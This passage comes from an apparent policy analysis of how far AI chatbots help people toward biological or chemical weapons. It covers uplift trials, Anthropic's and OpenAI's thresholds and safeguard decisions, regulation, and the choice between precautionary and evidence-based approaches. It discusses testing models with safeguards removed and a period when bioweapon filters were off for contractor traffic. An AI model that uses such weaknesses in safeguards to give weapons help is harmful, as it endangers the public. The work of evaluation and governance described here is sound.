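| Gupta and colleagues | For biology and chemistry, people with at least one relevant course but no degree in the subject |
| Reflection AI | People with no scientific education and at most an undergraduate education |

The near-zero scores in Reflection AI's trial may be partly due to its choice of participants. A biology student who has never grown cells may understand a chatbot's advice much better than someone who last studied science at school, so both models might have looked more helpful if the trial had recruited biology students.

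Researchers have good reasons to study beginners. Beginners are by far the largest group, so if AI made many of them capable, the number of possible attackers would grow greatly. They are also easier to recruit, and organisers can give them harmless tasks with a clear measure of success.

A finding of little uplift for beginners may not hold for experts. Hong and colleagues suggest that trained people can recognise wrong answers and ask better follow-up questions, so the errors that hindered Active Site's participants might affect experts much less. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* adds that experts may use AI to work in neighbouring fields, where they have general laboratory skills but lack specific knowledge. A trial that divides people into beginners and experts could miss this group.

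There is little public evidence about experts. OpenAI's 2024 exercise included 50 experts, and Gupta and colleagues list an Anthropic trial from the same year, with 30 experts, that found no significant uplift, but the models in both are long out of date. For newer work, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview as a source on controlled experiments.

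A small study by Esvelt, who had taught the MIT class, shows that much may depend on a particular kind of expertise. For *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (2025), Esvelt asked 12 people with graduate training in biology to predict the consequences of a hypothetical biological threat. None of them knew of a detailed report on the threat that was about to be published. Ten used Claude Sonnet 3.5 and web search, and two used only web search. After an hour, the Claude users averaged 28 points out of 100 and the other two averaged 43.

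The baseline group had only two people, so this comparison is almost worthless. Esvelt, who had helped write the report, also questioned Claude himself, trying not to give away the answers. Claude's resulting summary scored 80, while a smaller model questioned in the same way scored 5. Esvelt concludes that a model may help an expert who already suspects a danger before it can help one who does not.

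Another possible explanation, which he acknowledges, is that his questions led Claude towards the answers. Claude also graded the responses, although a human marker would have been better. Still, the participants' general training in biology did not enable them to get from Claude what someone familiar with the problem could. We may therefore learn little from a trial that averages over "experts" about the few who know exactly what to ask.

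Righetti, a senior author on Active Site's trial, explains why trials with experts are difficult to run in an essay for METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. He says that teams of experts are harder to recruit, that success is harder to define for new research than for a standard procedure, and that the work needs closer supervision because its results could be dangerous. He wants researchers to test designs for such trials now. This seems right, because researchers cannot answer the question about experts by running more trials with beginners, however large.

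### How long a result lasts

Setting up Active Site's trial took four people more than a year, and companies released four new leading models while it was running. People may also become better at using chatbots, which would make a finding of little uplift go out of date even faster.

The baseline result will stay useful for longer. Before the trial, experts disagreed widely about how many beginners could do such work without AI. They now have one measurement, 6.6% in eight weeks, which makes later trials easier to interpret. But a later trial will recruit different people, so it will need its own baseline group to compare with its chatbot users, not just the internet group of 2025.

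Righetti proposes running trials about twice a year and using cheaper tests for models released in between. He considers finding skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. He adds that the plan works only if developers can tighten their safeguards after a bad result, which they cannot reliably do for open-weight models they have already released.

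Twice-yearly trials would still have low statistical power. Researchers would need about four trials of Active Site's size to reach 320 people per group. At Righetti's pace this would take two years, so the combined result would average the effects of several generations of models. Larger trials would help, and so would tasks that more beginners can finish. If 30% of the internet group completed a task, organisers would need only about 42 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. But easier tasks are weaker evidence of whether a beginner could complete the whole route.

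## How do developers and regulators decide when the evidence is inconclusive?

A large laboratory trial takes more than a year to organise, but the leading AI companies release new models every few months, so they have to choose safeguards before anyone knows how much a model would help an attacker. To make these choices, Anthropic and OpenAI follow written rules that they drew up themselves.

### From threshold to safeguard

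Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains that the rules are the company's promises to introduce stricter safeguards if a model exceeds a certain level of capability.

A developer first writes a threshold, which is a written description of a dangerous ability. It then picks harmless tests to stand in for that ability and decides in advance which scores would be worrying. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls these scores "indicative thresholds". Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses.

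At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group then judges what the scores mean. It can decide that the model has crossed the threshold, decide that it has not, or ask for deeper research, such as testing by experts or a laboratory study. The group also considers how good the tests were, so a high score does not automatically mean the model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees it.

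A model judged to have reached OpenAI's "High" threshold needs safeguards before release. If it is judged to have reached "Critical", it also needs them during development, and OpenAI promises to halt development until it has worked out what those safeguards should be.

Evidence can show that a model has a dangerous capability, show that it doesn't, or do neither. The last outcome is the most common for current models, so how strict a policy is in practice depends on how the company treats an unclear result. A company that treats it as a pass changes nothing until someone proves danger, while one that treats it as a failure has to prove safety before it can use weaker protections.

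### Anthropic's decision of May 2025

For known weapons, Anthropic's policy treats an unclear result as a failure. It requires stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), if a model reaches the threshold or if the company has not established that the model is far enough below it. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 without having determined whether the model needed those protections. It had released all its earlier models under the weaker ASL-2.

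Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) states that in the company's planning trial, people with only internet access scored 25%, people with Claude Opus 4 scored 63% (±13 points), and people with the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42% (±11 points). The threshold for ASL-3 was a 2.8-fold improvement, or a score of 70%.

Opus 4's improvement of about 2.5 times was therefore below the threshold. But the top of its range, 76%, is three times the internet-only score, so the trial could not exclude an improvement above the threshold. The top of Sonnet 4's range, 53%, is only 2.1 times that score. This comparison ignores the uncertainty in the 25%, and Anthropic does not present it as the reason for its decision, but it shows how the same trial can rule out a capability for one model but not for another. The threshold is also easier to understand than the fivefold level that puzzled Ho and Berg, since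 the 70% score needed to reach it is at least possible.

Experts reached a similar conclusion. Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience questioned the models for three days. They thought Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in parts of acquiring a weapon, though it still made errors that would stop many people from succeeding. They found Sonnet 4 clearly weaker. In the planning trial, too, every plan made with Opus 4 contained critical failures. The evidence consisted of written plans and experts' impressions, and none of it showed that a beginner could make anything.

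Inconclusive evidence was enough for Anthropic to activate these protections for Opus 4, a decision it could reverse and that affected most users little. The new filters target extended help with weapons work and are not meant to block single, commonly available facts. Anthropic also added more than 100 security controls against theft of the model, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began preparing these measures before it had a model that might need them. Using them early gave it practice, and it said it might remove or adjust them if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold for requiring them.

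Anthropic had still not made that determination in February 2026, when it reported "high uncertainty" about whether its better-protected models met the threshold. By then ASL-3, which began as a provisional precaution, had become standard for any model about as capable as Opus 4 or more so, and Anthropic reserved its expensive uplift trials for weaker models that might qualify for ASL-2. This is a sensible way to spend money if the only purpose of a trial is to choose between two sets of safeguards, but it means that the company's strongest models get no new trial of this kind. The evidence in its risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 therefore included a trial of a model nine months older.

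Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model that Anthropic kept under ASL-2, scored 0.76 on one long virology task, where the threshold was 0.8. Small differences like this determine which models run without the stronger filters. The bird flu researcher in Anthropic's five cases was using weaker models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.

### OpenAI's decision of July 2025

Two months after Anthropic, OpenAI made a similar choice for ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI had already predicted in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that its coming models would reach the High level. As a precaution, it treated the model as High, although *ChatGPT agent*, the document published with the release, states that the company had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

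The test results were mixed:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 350 virology troubleshooting questions | Above the human average of 40%, but no better than earlier OpenAI models |
| 108 open-ended questions about faulty protocols | Best of the models tested, but below the median of 19 scientists with doctorates (42%) |
| Questions on tacit knowledge | Above the 80th percentile of experts with doctorates (63%), but below the experts' consensus answers (80%) |
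| Ten hard biology questions that depend on searching the literature | Four right, against an average of 1.5 for the earlier model o3 |

The last result, from SecureBio, looks like the best evidence of progress, but SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong, which favours any other model in the comparison. If ChatGPT agent had only o3's 15% chance on each question, it would still get four or more right about 5% of the time. The agent also apparently changed partway through testing and began answering after a single short step of reasoning, and its scores on two other tests then fell below o3's. An outsider who saw only those scores might have concluded that the new model was safer.

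Seven outside experts each spent three to five hours with a version of the model that did not refuse requests. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields. They also thought that inexperienced users would still need laboratory skills and judgement, and that the model's mistakes could set even semi-experienced people back by months. Their assessment only weakly supports applying a threshold about novices, but it gives somewhat stronger grounds for concern about people with some training.

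OpenAI's stated reason was that its earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and several improvements could together carry a model across it, even if each might look minor. This reasoning accounts for small increases that compound, but it would also apply to any slightly better model. It therefore supports acting early but does not help in deciding when the precaution could end.

Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025) quotes an OpenAI employee who could not say for sure that the model would enable a novice to cause biological harm, but thought releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". The safeguards included refusals and a system that flagged suspicious requests for expert review. In *Risky Business*, NTI praised OpenAI's decision as the kind of precaution that new technologies need. A few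 weeks later, in *GPT-5*, OpenAI repeated its reasoning almost word for word for its next main model, though it reportedly lowered that model's rating in the autumn.

### Two standards compared

The companies' thresholds for known weapons sound alike, but they differ in ways that affect what counts as evidence.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI ("High") |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the help | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | "Novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background |
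| How much help | Enough to "significantly help" | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to succeed |
| Compared with what | Not stated in the threshold; its trials use the internet | The tools available in 2021 |
| What they could then do | Create or obtain a weapon, and deploy it | Create a known biological or chemical threat |
| How bad it would be | Serious potential for catastrophic damage | Severe harm, such as thousands of deaths or grave injuries |

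OpenAI's threshold covers fewer of the steps to harm, since it requires only that the novice could create the threat. Its baseline is also stricter for the company. The comparison is with what was available in 2021, before ChatGPT, so OpenAI cannot argue that its model adds nothing to what rival chatbots already provide.

OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another company releases a model with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, then announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's. These conditions partly address the concern that companies will weaken their safeguards in response to one another, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

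Neither threshold contains a number. If a model raised a novice's chance of success from 1% to 3%, one reader could call the increase significant because the chance tripled, while another could dismiss it because 97% of novices would still fail. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the framework does not discuss the details of the tests either, so the standard in practice is whatever the company's experts accept at the time. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* advises building a margin of safety into thresholds because risk estimates are so uncertain, but that is hard to do when a threshold has no number.

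Both companies also rely mainly on biological evidence. OpenAI uses biological tests to rate chemical capability as well, because it thinks biological threats could be more severe. Anthropic gives priority to pathogens that could cause a pandemic, and argues that a chemical campaign on a comparable scale would need many smaller attacks, which would give authorities chances to notice. These are good reasons for testing biology first, but the focus on biology leaves very little direct evidence for the chemical half of each threshold.

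### The novel-weapons threshold

Anthropic has a second, higher threshold for weapons that nobody has made before, with the potential for damage far beyond that of COVID-19. It now calls the thresholds CB-1, for known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2, for novel ones. Its judgements on the two have moved apart:

| Date | Known weapons | Novel weapons |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 (Claude Opus 4) | Not ruled out | Need for still stronger protections ruled out |
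| February 2026 (Claude Opus 4.6) | Potentially met, with high uncertainty | Not met, with substantial uncertainty |
| June 2026 (Claude Mythos 5) | Treated as met | Not crossed, but a "much less clear judgment" |
| August 2026 (risk report) | Treated as met | Not crossed |

The automated tests of Opus 4.6 in February were not reassuring. The model scored 0.60 on a test of creative biological engineering, compared with 0.14 for people with doctorates. It also passed the lower of two thresholds on all six computational biology tasks and the upper threshold on three of them.

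Results from human participants led to the opposite judgement. In one trial, experts with doctorates used the model to help write a protocol for a difficult virology task. Their protocols averaged 5.6 critical failures, and Anthropic had decided that an average of at least 1.8 would count towards ruling the capability out. Other specialists found the model useful for summarising literature and generating ideas quickly, but noted overconfidence, invented citations and poor judgement about which ideas were worth pursuing. In a second trial, some examples alarmed a few of the experts, but none alarmed all of them.

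A result of 5.6 against 1.8 is much clearer than anything in the evidence on known weapons. But Anthropic admitted it had not yet worked out in detail which kinds of help would matter most for a novel weapon, so its tests may have missed some of them.

On 26 May 2026, Anthropic reworded the threshold, saying that the change was meant to track the threat of concern better (Anthropic, 2026). In February, the threshold was a model's ability to "significantly help" actors such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources. Accounts of the later documents describe a test of whether a model can replace the rare expertise that such a project needs.

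The difference became important within weeks. In its June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, but that without safeguards it could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That description comes close to meeting the February wording, but may fall short because it does not specify uplift towards a weapon worse than any past catastrophe. The new wording may be better, since experts get significant help from many ordinary tools, while replacing a scarce specialist would remove a bottleneck. Still, a company that revises a threshold shortly before a close decision should publish its verdict under both versions, so that readers can tell how much of the result comes from the model and how much from the wording.

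One study may explain why the June decision was close. According to jc-aiwiki's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, an unofficial summary of the system card, teams of general biologists using Mythos 5 outperformed teams of specialists in a tabletop exercise, done on paper. If this is right, the model substituted for some specialist knowledge, though only in planning.

The same month, Anthropic judged that the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 gives limited uplift to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons. It was unsure how much the model might speed up experts.

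Anthropic added protections without waiting for CB-2. Its *System Card* (2026) for the September models describes two configurations of one model, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, as with the previous models of this class. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards that stop it from performing some biology tasks. In February, by contrast, Anthropic had not extended its filters to all the uses that might contribute to a novel weapon, because doing so could obstruct beneficial research. Offering two versions reduces the potential obstruction, provided the company is good at deciding who gets which.

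### An uneven burden of proof

Some critics argue that a threshold like CB-2 is biased towards the finding "not crossed". No one is allowed to test the whole process of making a novel weapon, so there can never be direct proof that a model enables it. Evaluators therefore need good evidence about nearly every step to show that a model has crossed the threshold, but a single step where the model fails or the evidence is missing is enough to show that it has not.

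Suppose, with invented figures, that a project has six difficult steps and that a model really does help enough with all of them. If each test detects this 80% of the time, and the results are independent, the chance that all six tests detect it is

0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26

In the other 74% of cases, an evaluator could point to at least one step with no sign of sufficient help and conclude that the model had not crossed the threshold, so the bias can appear even when everyone acts in good faith.

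The argument does not apply equally to both of Anthropic's thresholds. For known weapons, the company could avoid ASL-3 only by ruling the danger out, so missing evidence counted against it. In June 2026, it said its judgement on novel weapons was much less clear than before, but still recorded "not crossed". If it had instead asked whether it could clearly rule the capability out, as it did for known weapons in 2025, the answer might well have been no. Whoever writes a policy can choose which way the burden of proof runs and state that choice openly.

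One argument for the stricter standard for novel weapons is that the safeguards would have to resist well-funded teams of experts and would obstruct much more legitimate science. Asking for more evidence is reasonable when a false alarm would do more harm. This supports a high standard for the most burdensome measures, but not for every measure.

One proposed remedy is to keep the thresholds as red lines and add warning levels between them. Each level would concern a bottleneck, and companies would define it by a measure such as how long a task takes with the model's help or how often an expert has to correct the model. They would commit in advance to the safeguard that reaching each level would trigger. For example, if biologists from another field using the model began to match specialists at one difficult task, the company might have to restrict the model's help with that task, even if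 those biologists still could not complete the rest of the project.

Anthropic's six computational biology tasks have lower and upper thresholds, but no commitment to a particular safeguard when a model passes them. Opus 4.6 passed all six lower thresholds and three upper ones. No particular safeguard followed, and Anthropic still listed continued monitoring as the protection against novel weapons.

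Setting warning levels would still require judgement, because someone has to choose the bottlenecks, and a badly chosen one could restrict useful research without hindering an attacker. Models might also pass the levels as quickly as they have saturated benchmarks, which would in effect make the restrictions permanent. The levels would be easier to defend if each came with a condition for lifting its restrictions, such as a trial showing that faster work on that step does not help people finish the next one.

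### Judging one's own model

In each of these decisions, the company that wanted to sell the model also chose the tests and interpreted the results. Ho and Berg note that developers have a reason to test or report too little, because a finding of danger brings extra work and delay. Companies can also have a reason to report danger, since they may like to be seen as both powerful and responsible. The two decisions of 2025 show that companies sometimes accept burdens without proof of danger, but Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes itself as a voluntary framework. Anthropic published five versions of it between February and July 2026.

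Outside evaluators such as Deloitte and SecureBio have helped design or run tests before release, which gave them access to models without safeguards. SecureBio found abilities in ChatGPT agent that OpenAI's own question sets had not revealed. But outside evaluators work at the company's invitation, and the company makes the decision.

Independent reviewers can criticise more freely but have access to less of the evidence. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* examined the public evidence for Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed CB-2. It noted that this conclusion depended heavily on studies with human participants. The reviewers knew of no automated test for the threshold more recent than May 2026, two model releases earlier. Studies with human participants are hard for others to repeat, so a close judgement that depends on them is difficult to check.

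Security is even harder for outsiders to assess. According to a commentary on OpenAI's release, *ChatGPT Agent*, a claim to have met the company's High security standard would be "basically unfalsifiable from the outside".

In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from known weapons as very low, largely because of its filters. It listed the users exempt from the filters: up to 10,000 people at a life sciences company, government users with security clearances, and a few hundred others. In its August report, the company disclosed that between May 2025 and April 2026 the filters had not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models to help improve them. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, about 50,000 people had this unfiltered access and produced about 133 million exchanges. Outside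 vendors had vetted them, but many vendors' checks were too weak to stop even the less capable attackers covered by CB-1.

Most of these exchanges were presumably routine work, and unfiltered access is not evidence of misuse. But the February assessment appears to have overlooked by far the largest group of ordinary workers whose access was unfiltered. Better biology tests would not have exposed the error, because it concerned whether a safeguard was switched on. A reviewer with access to Anthropic's systems might have found it sooner. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the error, but the public learned of it only because the company chose to report it.

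Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors, has had the power to request an outside review of the company's risk reports. Zvi (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not used this power for the August report, and thought it should next time. Webull, an investor news service, reported that Anthropic was by then acting as though its models had crossed the lower threshold, while maintaining that they could not replace the scarce expertise behind a novel weapon. This second claim most needs an independent check, because Anthropic itself had described the June version of it as a close call.

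### What the law requires

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define the point at which severe risks become intolerable, and 27 countries and the European Union said they would work on such thresholds too. The main official standards issued since then mostly require or encourage companies to set and publish their own thresholds.

The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has been binding on large developers since January 2026. NIST AI 800-1 is voluntary draft guidance from the US standards institute on managing the misuse of powerful models. Its second draft is dated January 2025.

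| | Estimating the risk | Showing marginal risk | Reporting incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, and compare this with criteria set in advance | No separate proof required | Serious incidents, within 10 days if someone has died |
| SB 53 | Publish how the company assesses catastrophic risk, and summaries of the results | Excludes information already public in a substantially similar form | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
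| NIST AI 800-1 (draft) | Recommended before release | Recommended as the basis of the assessment | Recommends watching for misuse and responding to it |

None of the three requires a past attack before safeguards apply, and none states how much uplift is too much. The Code comes closest to requiring a real estimate of risk. It allows the estimate to be in words instead of numbers, and it calls for a safety margin and, with some exceptions, the involvement of independent evaluators.

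SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model could do this, for example, by giving expert-level help with a biological or chemical weapon. Fifty is far below the thousands in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, so a company could meet its own standard and still have more to assess under the law. For this reason, Anthropic addresses the legal definition in separate documents.

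The exclusion for public information is a legal version of the counterfactual test. It works well for single facts but is harder to apply to the kind of help that worries most researchers. A chatbot that finds a mistake in someone's experiment may use only published knowledge, but no website contains the answer to that person's problem. The exclusion's wording does not settle whether this counts as "substantially similar" information, which could decide a case.

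SB 53's more important effect may be to make voluntary promises enforceable. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, or face fines. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as that document in California and also addresses the EU Code. When announcing it on 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The company can still rewrite the threshold, but it must publish and justify important changes. Enforcement makes a vague threshold safer for a company than a precise one, because a breach is harder to prove.

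### Users who ask for help with weapons

Incident reporting under these rules generally begins only after harm has occurred. The EU definition of a serious incident requires it, and SB 53's closest category is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The questions that hundreds of people reportedly asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons would not normally meet either definition. The company mostly decides whether to tell the police about such a user, and OpenAI's standard for doing so is an imminent and credible risk.

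A legal duty to report would have to set a lower standard without overwhelming the people who receive the reports. Suppose 100,000 users trigger a biology filter and ten of them mean harm. If reviewers flag nine of the ten and wrongly flag 1% of the others, they will report nine dangerous people and about 1,000 harmless ones to the authorities. Less than 1% of the reports would involve a real threat, and many of the rest would be about scientists, students and novelists.

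Requiring a second sign of intent, such as a named target or an attempt to buy materials, would remove most false alarms but miss a careful attacker who mentions neither. A company could send less certain cases to a specialist public health or security office instead of the police, withholding names until that office finds a reason to ask for them. The office could also notice when someone switches to another company's chatbot, as the operator of the chikungunya platform did after Anthropic banned its accounts.

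## How do precautionary and evidence-based approaches differ?

Taking a precautionary approach means acting against a serious possible harm before anyone has shown that it is likely. Anthropic did this when it gave Claude Opus 4 stronger safeguards without having established that the model needed them. Under an evidence-based approach, the strength of a measure depends on the strength of the evidence for it. Supporters of both approaches want evidence, but they disagree about who has to provide it and what should happen in the meantime.

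### Weak and strong versions

The precautionary approach comes from environmental policy. Governments first codified it globally in Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), according to GDRC's *The Rio Declaration*. Under Principle 15, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage".

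This is a weak version of precaution. It removes one excuse for delay, but somebody still has to point to a serious threat, and the measure has to be worth its cost. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and environmentalists issued in the United States in 1998, is a well-known strong version. It calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, and puts the burden of proof on those who want to carry it out. By this standard, an AI company would have to show that a model was safe before releasing it.

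Evidence-based approaches also vary in how much evidence they require. Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024) that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies, which implies that less committal policies need less evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes this article along with some more demanding statements. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted governments to keep to existing regulation until they understood the marginal risks of AI. Zoe Lofgren and other members of the US Congress objected to a California safety bill partly on the grounds that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties or create harmful weapons.

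| Position | Who has to show what | What happens in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Strong precaution (Wingspread) | The developer has to show that the model is safe | Restrictions apply |
| Weak precaution (Rio) | Supporters of a measure have to show a serious threat, but not with certainty | Cost-effective measures can go ahead |
| Moderate evidence-based policy (Bommasani) | Supporters of a highly committal measure have to provide strong evidence | Research and less committal measures can go ahead |
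| Strict evidence-based policy (Casado) | Supporters of any new rule have to show that AI adds risk | Existing law applies |

The two middle positions are close together. Moderate supporters of evidence-based policy want governments to act now by encouraging testing before release, making companies disclose more about their safety practices, and protecting outside researchers who probe models in good faith. They also favour stronger defences at other points on the route to harm, such as better checks by companies that sell biological materials, since these reduce the risk whether or not an attacker uses AI.

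### Inductive risk

A study of uplift can raise a false alarm or miss a real danger. Philosophers use the term inductive risk for the risk of harm from wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in "The Scientist *Qua* Scientist Makes Value Judgments" (1953) that evidence never proves a hypothesis, so anyone who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We should want more evidence that a medicine doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

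Scientists can't avoid such judgements by reporting probabilities and leaving the decision to others. Heather Douglas showed in "Inductive Risk and Values in Science" (2000) that similar judgements come up much earlier in research. One of her examples was a set of rat liver slides from a study of dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Pathologists examined the same slides and disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Counting borderline slides as tumours leads to more false alarms, and leaving them out leads to more missed dangers. Someone has to classify the slides before there is any probability to report. Experts who grade attack plans written with a chatbot have the same problem when it is unclear whether a plan would work.

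Active Site's laboratory trial shows how a statistical convention can decide the balance between false alarms and missed dangers without anyone discussing it. Its test had a 5% chance of a false alarm if chatbots made no difference, but about a 61% chance of missing a real doubling of the success rate. These odds might suit a scientific journal that wants to avoid publishing false discoveries, but they suit a decision about safeguards only if a false alarm would be much worse than a missed danger, and SecureBio believes the opposite. A government could therefore reasonably act on a result that scientists would reasonably not accept as a discovery.

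### A rule for deciding when to act

A simple calculation makes the role of these costs explicit. Let p be the probability of the harm, L the loss if it happens, C the cost of a measure against it, and e the share of the loss that the measure would avert on average. Without the measure, the expected loss is pL. With it, the expected loss is p(1 − e)L, plus the certain cost C. The measure is worth taking if

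C + p(1 − e)L < pL

which simplifies to

p > C / (eL)

If a measure costs 1 unit and would avert half of a 2,000-unit loss, it is worth taking when the probability of that loss exceeds 1 / (0.5 × 2,000), or 0.1%. It would be worth taking even if there were a 99.8% chance that the harm would never happen without it. If a measure with the same cost averted only 5% of the loss, the probability would have to exceed 1%.

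The probability p and the cost have to cover the same period, and p should include only harm that the measure could affect. If chatbot safeguards can prevent only attacks that depend on chatbots, p should be the increase in the probability of an attack due to AI, not the total probability.

Under this rule, two people can agree about the evidence and disagree about what to do. If both think the probability is 0.3%, someone who estimates the loss at 2,000 units will support the measure because their bar is 0.1%. Someone who estimates the loss at 200 units will oppose it because their bar is 1%, and more laboratory trials would not resolve the disagreement.

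### Where the rule fails

The rule needs a probability, and nobody has a reliable one for AI-enabled attacks. Among the Forecasting Research Institute's participants, the middle half of estimates for the risk of a human-caused outbreak ranged from 0.005% to 1%. A bar of 0.1% is well inside that range. The decision can also depend on how the estimates are combined. If nine experts put the probability at 0.01% and a tenth puts it at 5%, the median is 0.01% but the average is about 0.5%, so only the average would meet that bar. A rule based on expected losses should use the average if all ten experts deserve equal trust, but then the decision depends almost entirely on one person's estimate.

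Some critics conclude that such estimates are useless. In *AI Snake Oil*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this about the risk from artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most tasks), because no past data exist to calibrate predictions. The objection is weaker for biological attacks, because there are records of earlier plots and measurements of some of the steps. But nobody has measured how many people would attempt an attack if AI made it easier.

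Extreme losses cause a different problem. If the loss is 2 billion units instead of 2,000, the probability needed to justify a measure falls from 0.1% to one in a billion. Nobody can tell a probability of one in a billion from zero, so almost any measure passes. Even contradictory measures may pass. People could cite the possibility of an engineered pandemic to justify either blocking AI from biology or speeding up AI research on vaccines. A partial remedy is to count a catastrophe only if the people who raise it can describe a specific route to it, and to apply the same requirement to catastrophes that the measure itself might cause.

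The cost C is also hard to estimate, because much of it falls on legitimate research. Nobody records the experiments that scientists abandon because a chatbot refused to help, and some of that research would have protected people. Suppose a natural epidemic has a 2% chance of occurring each year and would also cost 2,000 units, and a restriction slows vaccine research enough to make epidemics 5% worse. This adds 2 units a year to the cost of the restriction. If it otherwise cost 1 unit, the bar triples from 0.1% to 0.3%. The restriction may also be unfair even if its benefits exceed its costs, because the people who lose from it are not the people who chose it.

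### The sceptical case

Peppin and colleagues set out the sceptical case in 2024, finding that the available studies did not support popular fears about AI and biological weapons. Three of the four studies they listed on planning with chatbots involved the same outside company, Gryphon Scientific, so the evidence came from a small group of people.

They were also sceptical about biological design tools. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, produced structures that were less useful for some drug research than experimentally measured ones. The data needed to train such tools was expensive and much of it was private, so they expected progress to be slow and uneven. They concluded that biological harm from AI was "a future risk rather than an immediate threat", but added that dismissing the possibility "would be irresponsible".

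Active Site's later trial supports Peppin and colleagues' view that the main barriers are in the laboratory, since it found no large benefit for beginners there. Their conclusion that chatbots did not meaningfully help people gather information and plan now looks weaker, because Zhang and colleagues' computer-based study and Anthropic's planning trial of Claude Opus 4 both found large gains. Genome models have also since designed working viruses, although these infect only bacteria. The review probably described the models of 2024 fairly, but citing it as evidence about those of 2026 would be a mistake.

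A sharper attack concerned open-weight models. *Propaganda or Science* (2023) is an essay by an anonymous blogger known as 1a3orn. AI researchers shared it on social media, according to Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*. The blogger checked every source on biological risk in a GovAI policy paper that warned against releasing some highly capable models, and applied two tests:

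- **Substitution:** does the AI system provide information that people could not easily get elsewhere?
- **Blocker:** is a lack of that information really what stops people from making a weapon?

The blocker test makes the same point about bottlenecks as the chain model.

The blogger judged that none of the sources passed. Some gave only background information, and Anthropic had published its conclusions but not the data behind them. Much of the rest led back to the classroom exercise at MIT, which had no comparison group, so many citations rested on one weak experiment. The blogger also pointed out that a study is poor evidence of danger if it could not have produced a reassuring result. A follow-up paper, whose participants used an open-weight model to research the 1918 influenza virus, also lacked an internet-only group. The researchers answered that chatbots make information easier to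 find and understand, even if it is available elsewhere. The blogger replied that someone could have said the same about Google when it was new, and few people would have wanted to ban search engines.

These criticisms of the evidence were largely correct. The follow-up paper acknowledged that, without a comparison group, it did not show that current open models significantly increased the risk for non-experts, but it maintained that future models might.

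### Replies to the critique

The most important reply was that the blogger had attacked a claim GovAI did not make. According to the comments on *Propaganda or Science*, a footnote in the policy paper states that it is not claiming existing models are already too risky. The paper recommended that developers assess each model and be willing not to release it. The blogger admitted paying too little attention to the difference between current and future models, but answered that the paper proposed policies for now while warning about models that might be far in the future. This seems a fair complaint, since a prediction about an unspecified future model can never be proved wrong. Such a prediction would be easier to assess if its supporters named a date or a level of ability.

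The essay quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, telling the US Congress that there was a "substantial risk" that within two to three years AI systems without safeguards could supply all the missing steps in making a biological weapon. That period has passed. Anthropic treats its strongest models as able to help significantly with known weapons, but no trial has shown that beginners can complete the work. Amodei predicted only a risk, so neither fact proves him right or wrong.

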